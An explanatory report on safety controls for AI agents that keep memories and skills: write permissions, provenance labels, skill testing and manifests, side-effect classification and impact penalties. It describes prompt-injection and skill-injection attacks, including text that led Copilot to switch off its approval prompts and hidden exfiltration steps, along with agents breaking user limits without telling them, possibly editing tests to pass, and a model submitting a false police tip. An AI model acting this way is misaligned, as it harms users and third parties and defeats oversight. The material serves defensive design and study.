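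Shao and colleagues studied agents that remember which actions earned good feedback. In one example, a customer service agent learns that refunds bring high ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. The researchers wrote 40 cases of this kind in sales, service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models. No model chose the harmful action without memories, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in more than 60% of cases when they had them.

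The contrast with the baseline is strong, but the researchers wrote the memories and chose ones that pointed towards a bad shortcut. The 60% therefore measures how models respond to misleading experience, not how often an agent will acquire it. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, so much of the harm seems to come from models relying too heavily on retrieved memories.

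In a smaller test by Shao and colleagues, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own memories while dealing with simulated customers for 100 rounds. The researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The test covered only one run and few questions, but it suggests that one misleading success can be enough to make an agent less safe, and that a firm that checks its agent only occasionally could miss the change.

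Stored code can also fail when the agent reuses it for a different job. In one case an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. In 25 tests with two related tasks each, eight models produced an unsafe result on the second task 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent skipped a check when using a sound tool. It is unclear how much reuse contributed to these failures without a comparison with agents that wrote new code for each task, since they might have made the same mistakes.

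### Changes to the agent's own settings

A harmful memory or skill can cause an action only if it leads the agent to make a call that the harness permits. An agent that can edit the harness's settings can loosen those permissions before making the call.

GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, had a vulnerability of this kind. Copilot could edit a settings file that controlled whether it had to ask before running a command. An outsider could plant text in material that Copilot read, and that text could lead it to switch off the approval prompts and then run commands on the developer's computer. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, a case of remote code execution in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. Schmotz and colleagues cite it among the known weaknesses of deployed assistants. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

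A vulnerability report proves that an attack is possible but gives no success rate, so this case cannot be compared with the benchmark figures as a measure of risk. The attacker needed little access, because Copilot already had permission to edit files in the project and the settings were in one of those files. The edit affected every later command, whereas the invoice agent's false memory took effect only when a relevant request came in.

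### Conflicts between a memory and a skill

Several stored skills and memories can enter the context together, and they may conflict. Suppose the owner once told the invoice agent never to pay more than €2,000 without asking, and the agent saved this as a memory. The firm's payment skill includes an instruction to immediately pay any invoice due within two days. An invoice for €5,000 then arrives the day before it is due. Both instructions are legitimate, and the harness has no rule for which takes precedence.

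*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested 52 conflicts between a memory and a skill. In 13 of them, the memory prohibited an action that the skill required, such as deleting records or emailing a client after hours. Each conflict ran three times per model and condition. Llama-3.3-70B took the prohibited action in 97% of runs, Llama-3.1-8B in 77%, and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%. If a firm switches models, its agent could therefore stop respecting a limit that nobody changed.

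The memory may not be why GPT-OSS-20B held back. The scoring counts any run without the prohibited tool call as a success for the memory, and Pandey never gave the models the skill alone. The model may just be cautious about irreversible actions. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B are also both small open-weight models, and Pandey tested none of the leading commercial ones.

Pandey then added a general rule that skills take precedence over memories in any conflict. The rule contained nothing about safety or permissions, but it raised the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B took the prohibited action from 28% to 90%. A developer who adds such a rule to settle conflicts over file formats or server addresses might also remove a limit the user had set. Even with the rule, Llama-3.3-70B followed the memory in 13% of conflicts over facts and 17% of those over format.

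The user is unlikely to find out there was a conflict. Across all four types of conflict, models settled the conflict with a tool call in 887 runs, and in 876 of those they wrote no text besides the call. The owner of the invoice agent would see a €5,000 payment with no sign that the agent had ignored an instruction. Only about 6% of all runs ended with the model stopping to ask the user.

Pandey argues that a prohibition should normally take precedence, because the agent can act later but often cannot undo an action. A late payment may incur a fee, and an attacker could plant a false prohibition to disrupt a firm's work. Those harms are usually smaller than losing the money, and an unpaid supplier will soon complain. If the €2,000 limit were an ask rule in the harness, it would hold whichever instruction the model followed.

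## Limits on what an agent may write to its own skills and memory

The firm can place a control at each step between the agent saving a skill or memory and that text causing a payment. The first control limits which folders the agent can write to, and the last restores an older version of the skill or memory after something has gone wrong.

### Writable folders and read-only files

The harness can confine the agent's writes to certain folders. The invoice agent might have one folder for notes and one for draft skills, with read-only access to the skills already in use and no access to the harness's settings. This prevents the agent from loosening its own permissions with a file edit, as Copilot could. It doesn't restrict what the agent writes in those folders, so the thief's bank details would still reach the notes.

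The limit has to cover every way an agent can change a file. Deep Agents, a toolkit from the company LangChain for building agents, lets developers set allow and deny rules for file paths. LangChain warns that these rules apply only to the toolkit's built-in file tools. They don't cover a developer's own tools or those connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools, and they don't stop a shell command from changing a file.

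Deep Agents applies the first rule that matches an operation and allows any operation that no rule matches. If a developer protects the settings file but forgets the skills folder, the agent can still write to its skills unless the last rule denies everything else. An agent can hand part of its task to sub-agents, which inherit its rules by default. But if the developer writes a separate list of rules for a sub-agent, that list replaces the parent's entirely, including the denials.

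Claude Code has narrower defaults. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, it can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders, unless the user explicitly permits more. Some paths there have extra protection, including the `.claude` folder, which holds much of Claude Code's configuration. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve a write to these protected paths in advance, because Claude Code checks the path before it checks the allow rules. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how each mode handles other writes.

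| Product and mode | Ordinary edits in the working folder | Writes to protected paths |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Allows | Asks the user |
| Claude Code, auto | Allows | A second model decides |
| Claude Code, don't ask | Denies unless already approved | Denies |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Allows | Allows |
| Deep Agents, no rules set | Allows | Allows, as it has no protected paths by default |

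Interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default, so a second model rather than a person decides whether Claude may change its own configuration. Claude Code removes tool results from the requests it sends to the second model, so hostile text in an email can't reach that model through them. The second model does read CLAUDE.md, the file of lasting instructions that the harness adds to every request, and Anthropic doesn't include this file in its list of protected files. A firm that relies on CLAUDE.md could add a deny rule for edits to it.

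Claude Code protects files in its configuration folders, but Anthropic exempts Markdown files in the agent's memory folders, so Claude can normally save a note without asking. The exceptions Anthropic names don't include skill folders, which suggests that a skill saved under `.claude` is still protected. The list only gives examples, though, so a firm should test this on the version it uses.

Anthropic says it protects these paths because they hold the state of the code repository and Claude's own configuration. It also protects any folder from which Claude Code automatically reloads and runs code, since a write there takes effect without a separate activation step. LangChain recommends read-only memory for organisation-wide policies and shared knowledge that only the application's own code should update. These reasons support stricter rules for shared or automatically loaded files than for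 private notes, but a private note can still be harmful, for example if it contains a thief's account number.

### Provenance labels that last between sessions

A provenance label on that note would record the email it came from, the date and whether anyone had confirmed the details. Ding and colleagues include an item's source, time and any transformation in its provenance, and argue that this record should survive every later stage of storage and use.

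The harness should write the label, because a model that treats the email as true might mark the details as confirmed. The label also has to appear in any summaries or copies of the content, and in the records of any payments that relied on it. If the memory software combines a confirmed note with an unconfirmed one, the safest choice is to label the result unconfirmed.

Labels help most when the harness enforces them, for example by refusing a payment whose account number comes only from an unconfirmed note. If the harness only adds the label to the context, the model may ignore it. But with strict labeling, an agent that reads email all day could end up with nearly everything it remembers labeled unconfirmed, and the firm would then have to confirm many harmless facts or stop enforcing the labels.

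Even an accurate label can't show that the content is true. An email from a supplier's hijacked account would carry the correct sender's address.

### Staging and testing a new skill

A staging area is a folder that the harness never loads from for ordinary work. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a system for managing agents' skills that uses one for revisions. Before an edit, the system backs up the version in use and copies the skill into a separate folder, where an agent edits the copy. Half-finished changes therefore can't affect other tasks, and somebody has time to inspect the draft.

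Staging adds only a delay if the software activates every draft automatically. Before learning from past attempts, *SkillsVote* discards failures and cases where the cause of the result is unclear. This removes many useless lessons, but not those drawn from apparent successes, such as an unjustified refund that earned a high rating.

Tests can catch some faulty skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that tests its skills before reusing them and rewrites those that fail. Each skill runs in its own isolated container, which limits the damage a bad draft can do during testing.

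Badhe and colleagues write the general requirement as an optimisation problem:

s* = arg max E[R(s, x)], subject to V(s*) = 1

Here R(s, x) is the reward from using skill s in situation x, and V is 1 if the skill passes the required checks and 0 if it doesn't. A skill can't enter the library without passing, however useful it seems. The checks vary widely across the existing systems they compare. SkillRL and Voyager use unit tests, which check code against known answers. AutoSkill and EvoSkill ask a language model to judge the skill, and Skill0 has no check.

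The firm could test the invoice agent's filing skill on old invoices whose correct entries it already knows. If one of them has prices that exclude tax, the test will expose a skill that always enters the total as it stands, but it won't reveal errors on kinds of invoice that nobody included. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), which proposes designs for systems that use skills, notes that testing is also difficult because a skill should work in many settings, while a test needs criteria precise enough to apply.

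A person reviewing the draft can notice that it omits a kind of invoice or includes an instruction that makes no business sense. But reviewers get tired, and earlier experiments showed that an attack can be split across entries that each look harmless. Tests and review therefore complement each other, as long as the agent doesn't control both.

### Why the writer should not activate its own skill

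If the invoice agent writes both the filing skill and its tests, the same misunderstanding about tax may appear in both. If it can edit existing tests, it may also make a failing test pass by changing the expected answer. A sensible rule is to let the agent propose a skill, but activate it only after a person approves it or it passes tests the agent can't change.

*VST* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that look for profitable trading signals. One component makes forecasts, and separate evaluators judge the results using their own stored criteria. The evaluators never see the forecasts when they revise those criteria, and each revision takes effect only after the system has decided the current case. Without this separation, the evaluators could gradually learn to agree with a successful forecaster.

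The rule resembles a protection that operating systems apply to computer memory. They can make each block of memory, called a page, writable or executable, but not both at once. If an attacker gets harmful code into a writable page, the processor won't run it. A program that legitimately creates code must make the page executable in a separate step. In this analogy, the draft folder is writable, the active skills folder is executable, and activation moves a skill from the first to the second.

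The comparison fails because a processor distinguishes between reading data and executing instructions, while a model reads everything in its context as text. A sentence in an ordinary note can influence the model as much as one in an approved skill. The harness can keep drafts out of the context during other work, but it can't keep memories out, because they are only useful if the model reads them.

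Memory protection has another weakness that carries over to agents. An attacker who can't run new code can sometimes link together pieces of code already marked executable to do something harmful. Similarly, the thief doesn't need to alter the firm's approved payment skill if a false memory can make that skill pay the wrong account. The firm therefore still has to check the payment, even though separating writing from activation protects the skill.

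Separate files are not enough if one process can change them all. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system with separate components for its general safety instructions, its memories, its skills, its permission policy and its policy for using a guard model, which judges whether actions are safe. After each task, the system updates them together:

H_{t+1} = U_H(H_t, τ_t, f_t)

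H_t is the set of components before task t, τ_t is the record of the task, f_t is the feedback on it, and U_H is the automatic update. The separation makes it easier to see what changed, but one misleading task could alter both a skill and the permissions meant to limit it.

The updates improved safety in tests. Over 1,024 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent caused an unsafe outcome in 28.4% of tasks when the components stayed fixed and 18.0% when the system updated them. Task success rose from 43.8% to 75.2%. Retraining the guard model halfway through lowered the unsafe rate further, to 14.0%.

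These results are a good argument against freezing everything an agent learns. However, the feedback came from the benchmarks' official scoring, and few firms would have feedback that reliable after every task. A firm could let the system propose changes to all five components but require a person to approve any change to the permission policy.

### Checking what a skill is able to do

Skills are easier to review if each comes with a manifest, a machine-readable list of the capabilities it needs. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes signed manifests with four levels of verification: unverified, declared, tested and formal. While a skill is unverified, a person must approve every irreversible call. At the declared level, an authorised signer has examined the skill and attested that its effects stay within the list, so the harness allows those calls without approval and logs them.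 The harness also rejects any manifest that claims a higher level than its signer may grant.

The formal level requires a proof that software can check. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out how to produce one. If D is the set of declared capabilities and Π(τ) the set that appears in the record of a session, the goal is Π(τ) ⊆ D. Metere combines three checks:

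1. An analyser reads each of the skill's scripts without running it and works out every effect the script could have. It deliberately overestimates, so it may flag a harmless script but shouldn't miss a harmful effect. If a script builds new code as it runs, the analyser assumes that anything could happen, and the skill fails.
2. The harness passes on a tool call only if its capability is in D. This covers calls that come from the model rather than from a script.
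3. A search looks for any sequence of up to K calls that could change something without an approved entry in the log. There are (|D| + 1)^K possible sequences, or about 214 million for ten capabilities and eight calls.

Metere's proof is incomplete. The definition of Π(τ) includes calls that the harness blocks, and the model can still attempt an undeclared call. The checks can therefore support only the claim that no undeclared capability takes effect, though this is what a firm cares about most. The proof also assumes an analyser that never misses an effect, whereas the published software looks for known patterns in scripts. The software's third check tries every sequence, which is impractical for the roughly 100 calls that Metere expects between the harness's own log checks.

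Metere reports 53 passing software tests and a demonstration skill, but no trials against attackers. The approach can't catch misuse of a declared capability or, as Metere acknowledges, the disclosure of private information in an ordinary reply. It could usefully confirm that the filing skill has no way to make payments, though it wouldn't show whether the entries are correct.

### SkillGuard

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces manifests while the agent works and measures how many attacks get through. It divides a skill's influence into two planes. The context plane covers what the skill adds to the model's context, including instructions, examples, retrieved documents and memories. The action plane covers what the skill leads the agent to do, such as changing files, running code, using the network or handing work to another agent.

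Each entry in a SkillGuard manifest names a capability and specifies whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. It can also restrict the capability, for example to files in the working folder. The permission categories cover familiar actions such as deleting a file, as well as loading outside content into the context and changing the harness's own policy. To check that the categories were broad enough, Pan and colleagues examined 1,260 skills from a public marketplace. They found 1,408 references to things a permission might protect, and all but one fitted an existing category.

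SkillGuard enforces the manifest in four steps:

1. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the manifest's permissions to those for the session. A stricter design would let a skill narrow the session's permissions but never add to them.
2. Before each tool call, it translates the call into one of its capabilities and looks for a matching permission.
3. If the capability is undeclared, breaks a constraint or is especially dangerous, SkillGuard asks the user, who can allow it once, allow it for the session or deny it.
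4. For a shell command, a helper agent reads the command and any scripts it uses, then lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks each of them and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

In one test, an attacker added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script that sent the document to the attacker's server. The helper found that the script needed to post data to the web, which the manifest didn't allow, so SkillGuard blocked it.

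Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills from the *Skill-Inject* benchmark with three coding agents. Each attack had two versions, an obvious one and one that blended into the skill's normal instructions. The table shows results without and then with SkillGuard. The task figures come from runs with the blended attacks.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Average time per run |
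|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% | 258 s → 343 s |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% | 190 s → 365 s |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% | 338 s → 193 s |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% | Not reported |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but its benefits and drawbacks varied widely between agents. Codex CLI had the largest proportional fall in successful attacks, but it completed eight fewer of its 41 legitimate tasks. Pan and colleagues call this decrease slight, yet a firm would probably notice if its agent failed a fifth of the tasks it used to complete. Claude Code had only one fewer successful attack in each column, which is weak evidence of any effect. SkillGuard increased token use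 by an average of 24.7% across the three agents. Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an action, while the other two kept trying.

No real users took part in the tests, which approved every permission in the manifest and blocked everything else. Pan and colleagues argue that SkillGuard would do better in practice, since users could deny suspicious requests. But it could also do worse, because users might approve undeclared requests that the tests blocked, particularly after many prompts.

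The manifests were also unusually trustworthy, because two of the researchers wrote them from the safe version of each skill before testing the harmful one. This matches a case where someone tampers with a skill after the firm has approved its manifest. But a criminal who publishes a new skill could also write its manifest and declare the network access the attack needs.

The attacks that got through show how little control SkillGuard has over the context plane. One skill told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which required only ordinary editing permissions. Another told it to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address, using the same permissions as a normal email. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting which web addresses a skill can contact. That would help against the false backup, but the forwarded emails could go through the approved email service,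 so the firm would have to restrict recipients instead. A payment to the thief would also get through if the skill already had permission to pay suppliers.

### Version history, expiry and rollback

*Agent Skill Security* (2026) points out that updates to a skill may enter an agent's work without human review, so the trust the skill earned when it was first published may no longer fit what it does. The harness can prevent this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the skill's files, and refusing to load the skill if its hash has changed. Metere's software also repeats its checks when the harness starts. A hash can't detect changes in an outside service the skill relies on, and it offers no protection if the approved version was already harmful.

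An expiry date removes a skill or memory from use unless somebody renews it. This limits the damage from old prices and forgotten procedures, but a thief who plants an entry may need it to last only a day. Expiry is risky for memories that restrict the agent. Once an instruction to ask the owner before paying more than €2,000 expires, the agent may start making larger payments without asking. Restrictions should therefore stay in force until the owner removes them.

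Rollback returns the store to an earlier state. This is simple for a single skill if the system keeps backups, as *SkillsVote* does, but harder for memories, because the agent may have used a false memory to write others. Restoring the whole store would also delete every useful note written since the backup. With good provenance labels, the owner can instead remove the false memory and everything derived from it.

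Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored information. They also warn that it creates a new target for attack, since anyone who can restore old files could bring back a skill the firm withdrew as unsafe. Restoring a skill should therefore require the same approval as activating one.

The firm also needs to know what the agent did with the bad version. *Harnessing Agent Skills* proposes a record for each run that links the skills involved to evidence of what happened. The owner could use these records to list the affected entries or payments.

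### The filing skill and the new bank details

The invoice agent writes its filing skill in the draft folder, with a manifest that lets the skill read invoices, save documents and add entries to the accounts. The skill doesn't need to make payments or delete anything. The firm runs the draft on old invoices, including one with prices before tax, a credit note and a duplicate. The owner reads the skill, activates that exact version and keeps the previous one. If the agent improves the skill next month, it starts again with a new draft.

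The harness saves the bank details with a label showing that they came from an email and are unconfirmed. Testing them wouldn't help, because a thief's account number can be valid. An employee calls the supplier on a number the firm already had, since the number in the email may belong to a thief. If the supplier confirms the change, the employee updates the supplier's record in the accounts, which the agent can read but not edit.

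The payment tool should take the account number from that record and ignore any number in the agent's memory. This protects the payment even if a summary omits the label or the model overlooks it. If the supplier knows nothing about the change, the owner can use the label to find and delete the note, along with anything the agent later wrote because of it.

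## Which actions count as having side effects

The invoice agent's payments now go only to account numbers in the firm's accounts, but the agent also opens web pages, answers suppliers and fills in forms on customers' websites. The firm has to decide which of these calls the harness may run without a check. A rule that checks every write but no reads would miss some harmful reads and check many harmless writes.

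The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example of a harmful read-only action. A user mentions his income and social security number and asks whether he qualifies for a tax credit. The agent finds a web page that recommends adding both numbers to a web address for an instant answer. Opening that address only fetches a page, but the request sends the numbers to whoever runs the site. OpenAI therefore counts web requests that contain sensitive user data as side effects, even when they only fetch something.

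The list also includes buying tickets, handing work to a sub-agent and even generating text, which may use the user's time and money. If generating text counts, every step of the agent loop has a side effect, so the harness can't use the label alone to decide which calls to stop. It also needs information about what kind of effect a call has and how hard that effect would be to undo.

### Five kinds of effect

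Most of what can go wrong with the invoice agent's calls falls under five headings.

| Effect | Example | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes something outside the agent's own stores | Submits an invoice through a customer's website | The agent, if the site lets it cancel the entry |
| Discloses data | Opens a web address that contains a customer's tax number | Nobody, since the recipient may already have copied it |
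| Spends money | Pays a supplier | Usually the supplier, by refunding the payment |
| Binds a person | Accepts a supplier's new terms by email | The supplier, if it agrees to release the firm |
| Creates new access | Shares the accounts folder with an outside bookkeeper | The owner, although the bookkeeper keeps any copies |

One call can have several of these effects. Ordering paper from a new supplier spends money, gives the supplier the firm's address and may bind the firm to a minimum order. OpenAI's list has no separate item for binding a person, but a firm should add one, because an email can commit the firm to a year of purchases without making a payment. Whether an agent's acceptance is legally binding depends on the contract and the law, but the supplier may start work either way.

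Delegation has no row of its own because its effects depend on what the sub-agent can do. Asking a sub-agent to add up a column of figures is harmless. But asking one with access to the bank to "sort out" an unpaid invoice could lead to a payment.

Whether an action can be undone is separate from what kind of effect it has. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and delete six months of old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the agent to show him the newsletters first and to suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving and deleting both change the mailbox, but he can get an archived email back. Whether he can recover a deleted one depends on the software, since some mailboxes keep deleted messages in a bin for weeks and others erase them immediately.

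### What a web request's method reveals

The harness can get some of this information from the web requests. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, gives each request a method. GET fetches a page, POST sends data for the site to process, and DELETE removes something. The current standard, RFC 9110, classes some methods as safe. Infusionsoft's developer guide *HTTP Methods* summarises the standard as saying that a method is safe if the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe by this definition, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE are not.

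The standard also defines some methods as idempotent, meaning that sending the same request twice is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. DELETE is idempotent because deleting a record a second time changes nothing further. The harness can use this property to decide whether to retry a request after a lost connection, but idempotence doesn't determine whether the deleted record can be recovered.

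A harness could let GET requests through and check the rest. This rule is simple to apply and doesn't depend on the model's own description of what it is doing, but it works only if websites follow the HTTP standard. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, puts the responsibility on the application behind each site, because the web server software can't enforce the standard. Some applications don't follow it. For example, if a supplier's email contains a link that confirms an order for paper as soon as someone opens it, the agent can place the order while trying to find out what the link is for. RFC 9110 holds the site's owner responsible, but the firm using the agent may still receive paper it didn't mean to order.

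Even on a site that follows the standard, "safe" refers only to the server's state. The request with the social security number could leave the server unchanged and still disclose the number.

Checking every POST request causes the opposite problem, because sites often use POST for long searches that don't change anything. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes a safe method for such searches. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as RFC 10008. If sites adopt QUERY, harnesses will be able to distinguish more searches from submissions. A QUERY request could still contain a customer's tax number, so the harness would also have to check its contents.

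### Tool annotations are only hints

Many of an agent's tools don't expose their web requests to the harness. The agent may reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which the program that supplies a tool, called a server, can attach annotations that describe how the tool behaves. The MCP maintainers (2026) explain four of these annotations on the protocol's blog.

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
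|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | It may change it |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something or only add to it | They can destroy |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It is not |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | It does |

Many servers provide no annotations, which leaves harnesses to rely on MCP's defaults. These are cautious, but harnesses vary in how strictly they apply them. Annotations are also only hints. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, so MCP requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

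Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked while reviewing the original proposal how a harness could use a flag it can't trust. Part of the answer is that some false hints do more damage than others. If an unknown server wrongly labels a tool as destructive, the owner sees an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly labels the tool as read-only, the owner may never see a prompt they needed. A firm could therefore accept any server's hint that a tool is risky, but accept hints that a tool is safe only from servers it runs itself.

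Even when a developer annotates a tool honestly, the annotations omit much of what the firm needs to know. None of the four covers spending money or binding a person, and a payment tool's developer could reasonably argue that a payment only adds an entry to the bank's records. `openWorldHint` covers both reading a stranger's text and sending a stranger data, which are different risks. A post on the MCP Blog (2026) describes two possible additions, one for tools that can send data out and one for tools whose effects someone can reverse. The second differs from `destructiveHint` because moving a file to the bin is destructive but reversible.

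An annotation on a single tool cannot describe what several tools can do together. Searching a mailbox or reading a web page about the weather discloses nothing to outsiders. An agent that can do both, and can also send messages, has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Text written by a stranger can then lead the agent to find private data and send it out. The MCP maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

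One proposal for MCP would keep track of this by labelling the results of calls as well as the tools. Sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall. If ℓ_t is the sensitivity of what the agent reads at step t, the session's level would be:

L_t = max(L_{t−1}, ℓ_t)

A web search would then count as low-risk before the agent opens the payroll file and high-risk afterwards. But an agent such as the invoice agent reads private data in almost every session, often in its first few calls, so most of its later web requests would count as high-risk. The owner could soon be approving dozens of harmless requests.

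### The effect of a particular call

The same tool can have different effects depending on how the agent uses it. Emailing the owner discloses nothing new, but sending the same email to every customer could disclose a great deal. Adding an event to the firm's calendar is easy to undo, unless the event has guests and the software immediately sends them invitations. The harness should classify each call by its contents and destination as well as its tool.

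Ordinary software can easily check some of this. The harness can check the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment and the address of a website, and it can search a request for numbers that match the firm's customer records. The search will miss data that the agent has reworded or encoded. For the firm's own systems, a developer can also run the call on a copy of the database and compare the copy before and after. The comparison shows every record the call changes, but not what a customer will do after reading an email.

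*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate effects without running the real tools. One language model simulates plausible results from the tools, and another assesses whether the agent's actions would have caused harm. The researchers tested 36 sets of tools in 144 cases. Human reviewers agreed that 68.8% of the failures this method found could really have happened. The method is useful for finding risky kinds of call before a firm connects an agent to its systems, but it would be a poor basis for deciding on a single payment, since nearly a third of the failures it reported were false or unrealistic.

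### Two attempts to measure side effects

Before language models could use tools, reinforcement learning researchers tried to express side effects as a single number. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. If the designer subtracts this number from the reward as a penalty, the agent should learn to avoid side effects without a list of everything it must not do.

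*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) bases the penalty on the situations that the agent can no longer bring about:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_{x∈S} max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, s′ is the baseline, meaning the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and S is the set of all possible states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. The penalty d is then the fraction of all possible states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach from s. The agent's reward falls by β × d, and the designer chooses β to set how cautious the agent should be.

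Suppose a mailbox contains one promotional email and has only four possible states. The agent can move the email between the inbox and the archive, delete it permanently, and add or remove a note to the owner about the deletion.

| State of the mailbox | Reachable if the agent does nothing | Reachable after archiving | Reachable after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in the inbox | 1 | 1 | 0 |
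| Email in the archive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Email deleted, no note | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Email deleted, note for the owner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deletion makes two of the four states unreachable, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Archiving makes none unreachable and scores 0. These scores agree with OpenAI's advice to archive the emails, even though the formula has no built-in rule that deletion is worse.

A finer version of R also counts the steps needed to reach a state. If each step multiplies R by 0.9, archiving scores 0.025, because the agent would need one step to move the email back, and deletion scores 0.475.

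What counts as a side effect also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the mailbox as it was at the start, the agent could lose reward when a new email arrives that it had nothing to do with. Comparing the mailbox with what would have happened without the agent avoids this, but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the owner asks the agent to save an email that the mailbox is about to erase automatically. The agent could save it, collect the reward and then delete it to match the baseline, in which the email would be gone. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that same step, so the later deletion counts as a new side effect.

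*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures changes in what the agent could achieve, instead of counting states:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Each i is an auxiliary goal that the agent isn't pursuing. Q_i(s, a) is how much reward the agent could earn for that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Q_i(s, ∅) is the same figure if it did nothing now. The designer scales the penalty and subtracts it from the agent's reward. In experiments in simple grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals made the agent avoid side effects.

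The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 1: showing the owner the promotional email, and listing the firm's salaries from a payroll folder that the agent can't open. Deleting the email scores |0 − 1| + |0 − 0| = 1. Now suppose a colleague offers the agent access to the payroll folder, and the offer lapses unless the agent accepts at once. Accepting scores |1 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 1. Relative reachability would score it 0, because access opens new states without closing any. Attainable utility preservation can therefore penalize gaining new access, but it would barely penalize accepting an offer that stayed open, since the agent could always accept it later.

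Neither measure is good at detecting a false statement to a stranger. Suppose the invoice agent emails a stranger and falsely claims that one of the firm's suppliers is bankrupt. In a model of the mailbox, the only change is an extra message in the sent folder, which the agent can delete, so relative reachability gives a score of 0. If the designer added the stranger's beliefs to the model, sending the email would cut off every state in which the stranger has never heard the claim, but so would sending a true claim. Attainable utility preservation can also miss the lie, because the lie may not affect the agent's ability to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Both formulas measure lost or gained options, while the harm here comes from the stranger believing something false.

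Both measures are also impractical here because they need a model of what the agent could do from each state, and nobody has one for an agent with a web browser. Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model read the messages and judge the harm. The language model could detect a false claim about a supplier if it had the facts to recognise the claim as false.

### A false police tip and a real government form

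In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models did things on real websites that they should not have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They are a useful test of the five headings because the people who set up the tasks had not planned for the effects.

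On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model submitted a tip that began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone matching the description. The page didn't describe a suspect, as Search Engine Journal points out, and the model left the name and contact fields blank.

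According to reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. The tip to the police doesn't clearly break any of these rules. It also counts as non-destructive under MCP's `destructiveHint`, since it only adds a record to the police's files. Relative reachability would probably score it close to 0 as well.

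Under the five headings, the tip changes something outside the agent's own stores, and the agent had no obvious way to withdraw it, which would be enough for a harness to stop it. A rule based on request methods would probably have stopped it too, because websites normally use POST for such forms. But the headings would put the tip in the same class as an ordinary question on a shop's contact page. They don't cover whether a statement is true or what the recipient might do about it, so a firm needs to consider those separately for any message to the police, a court or a customer.

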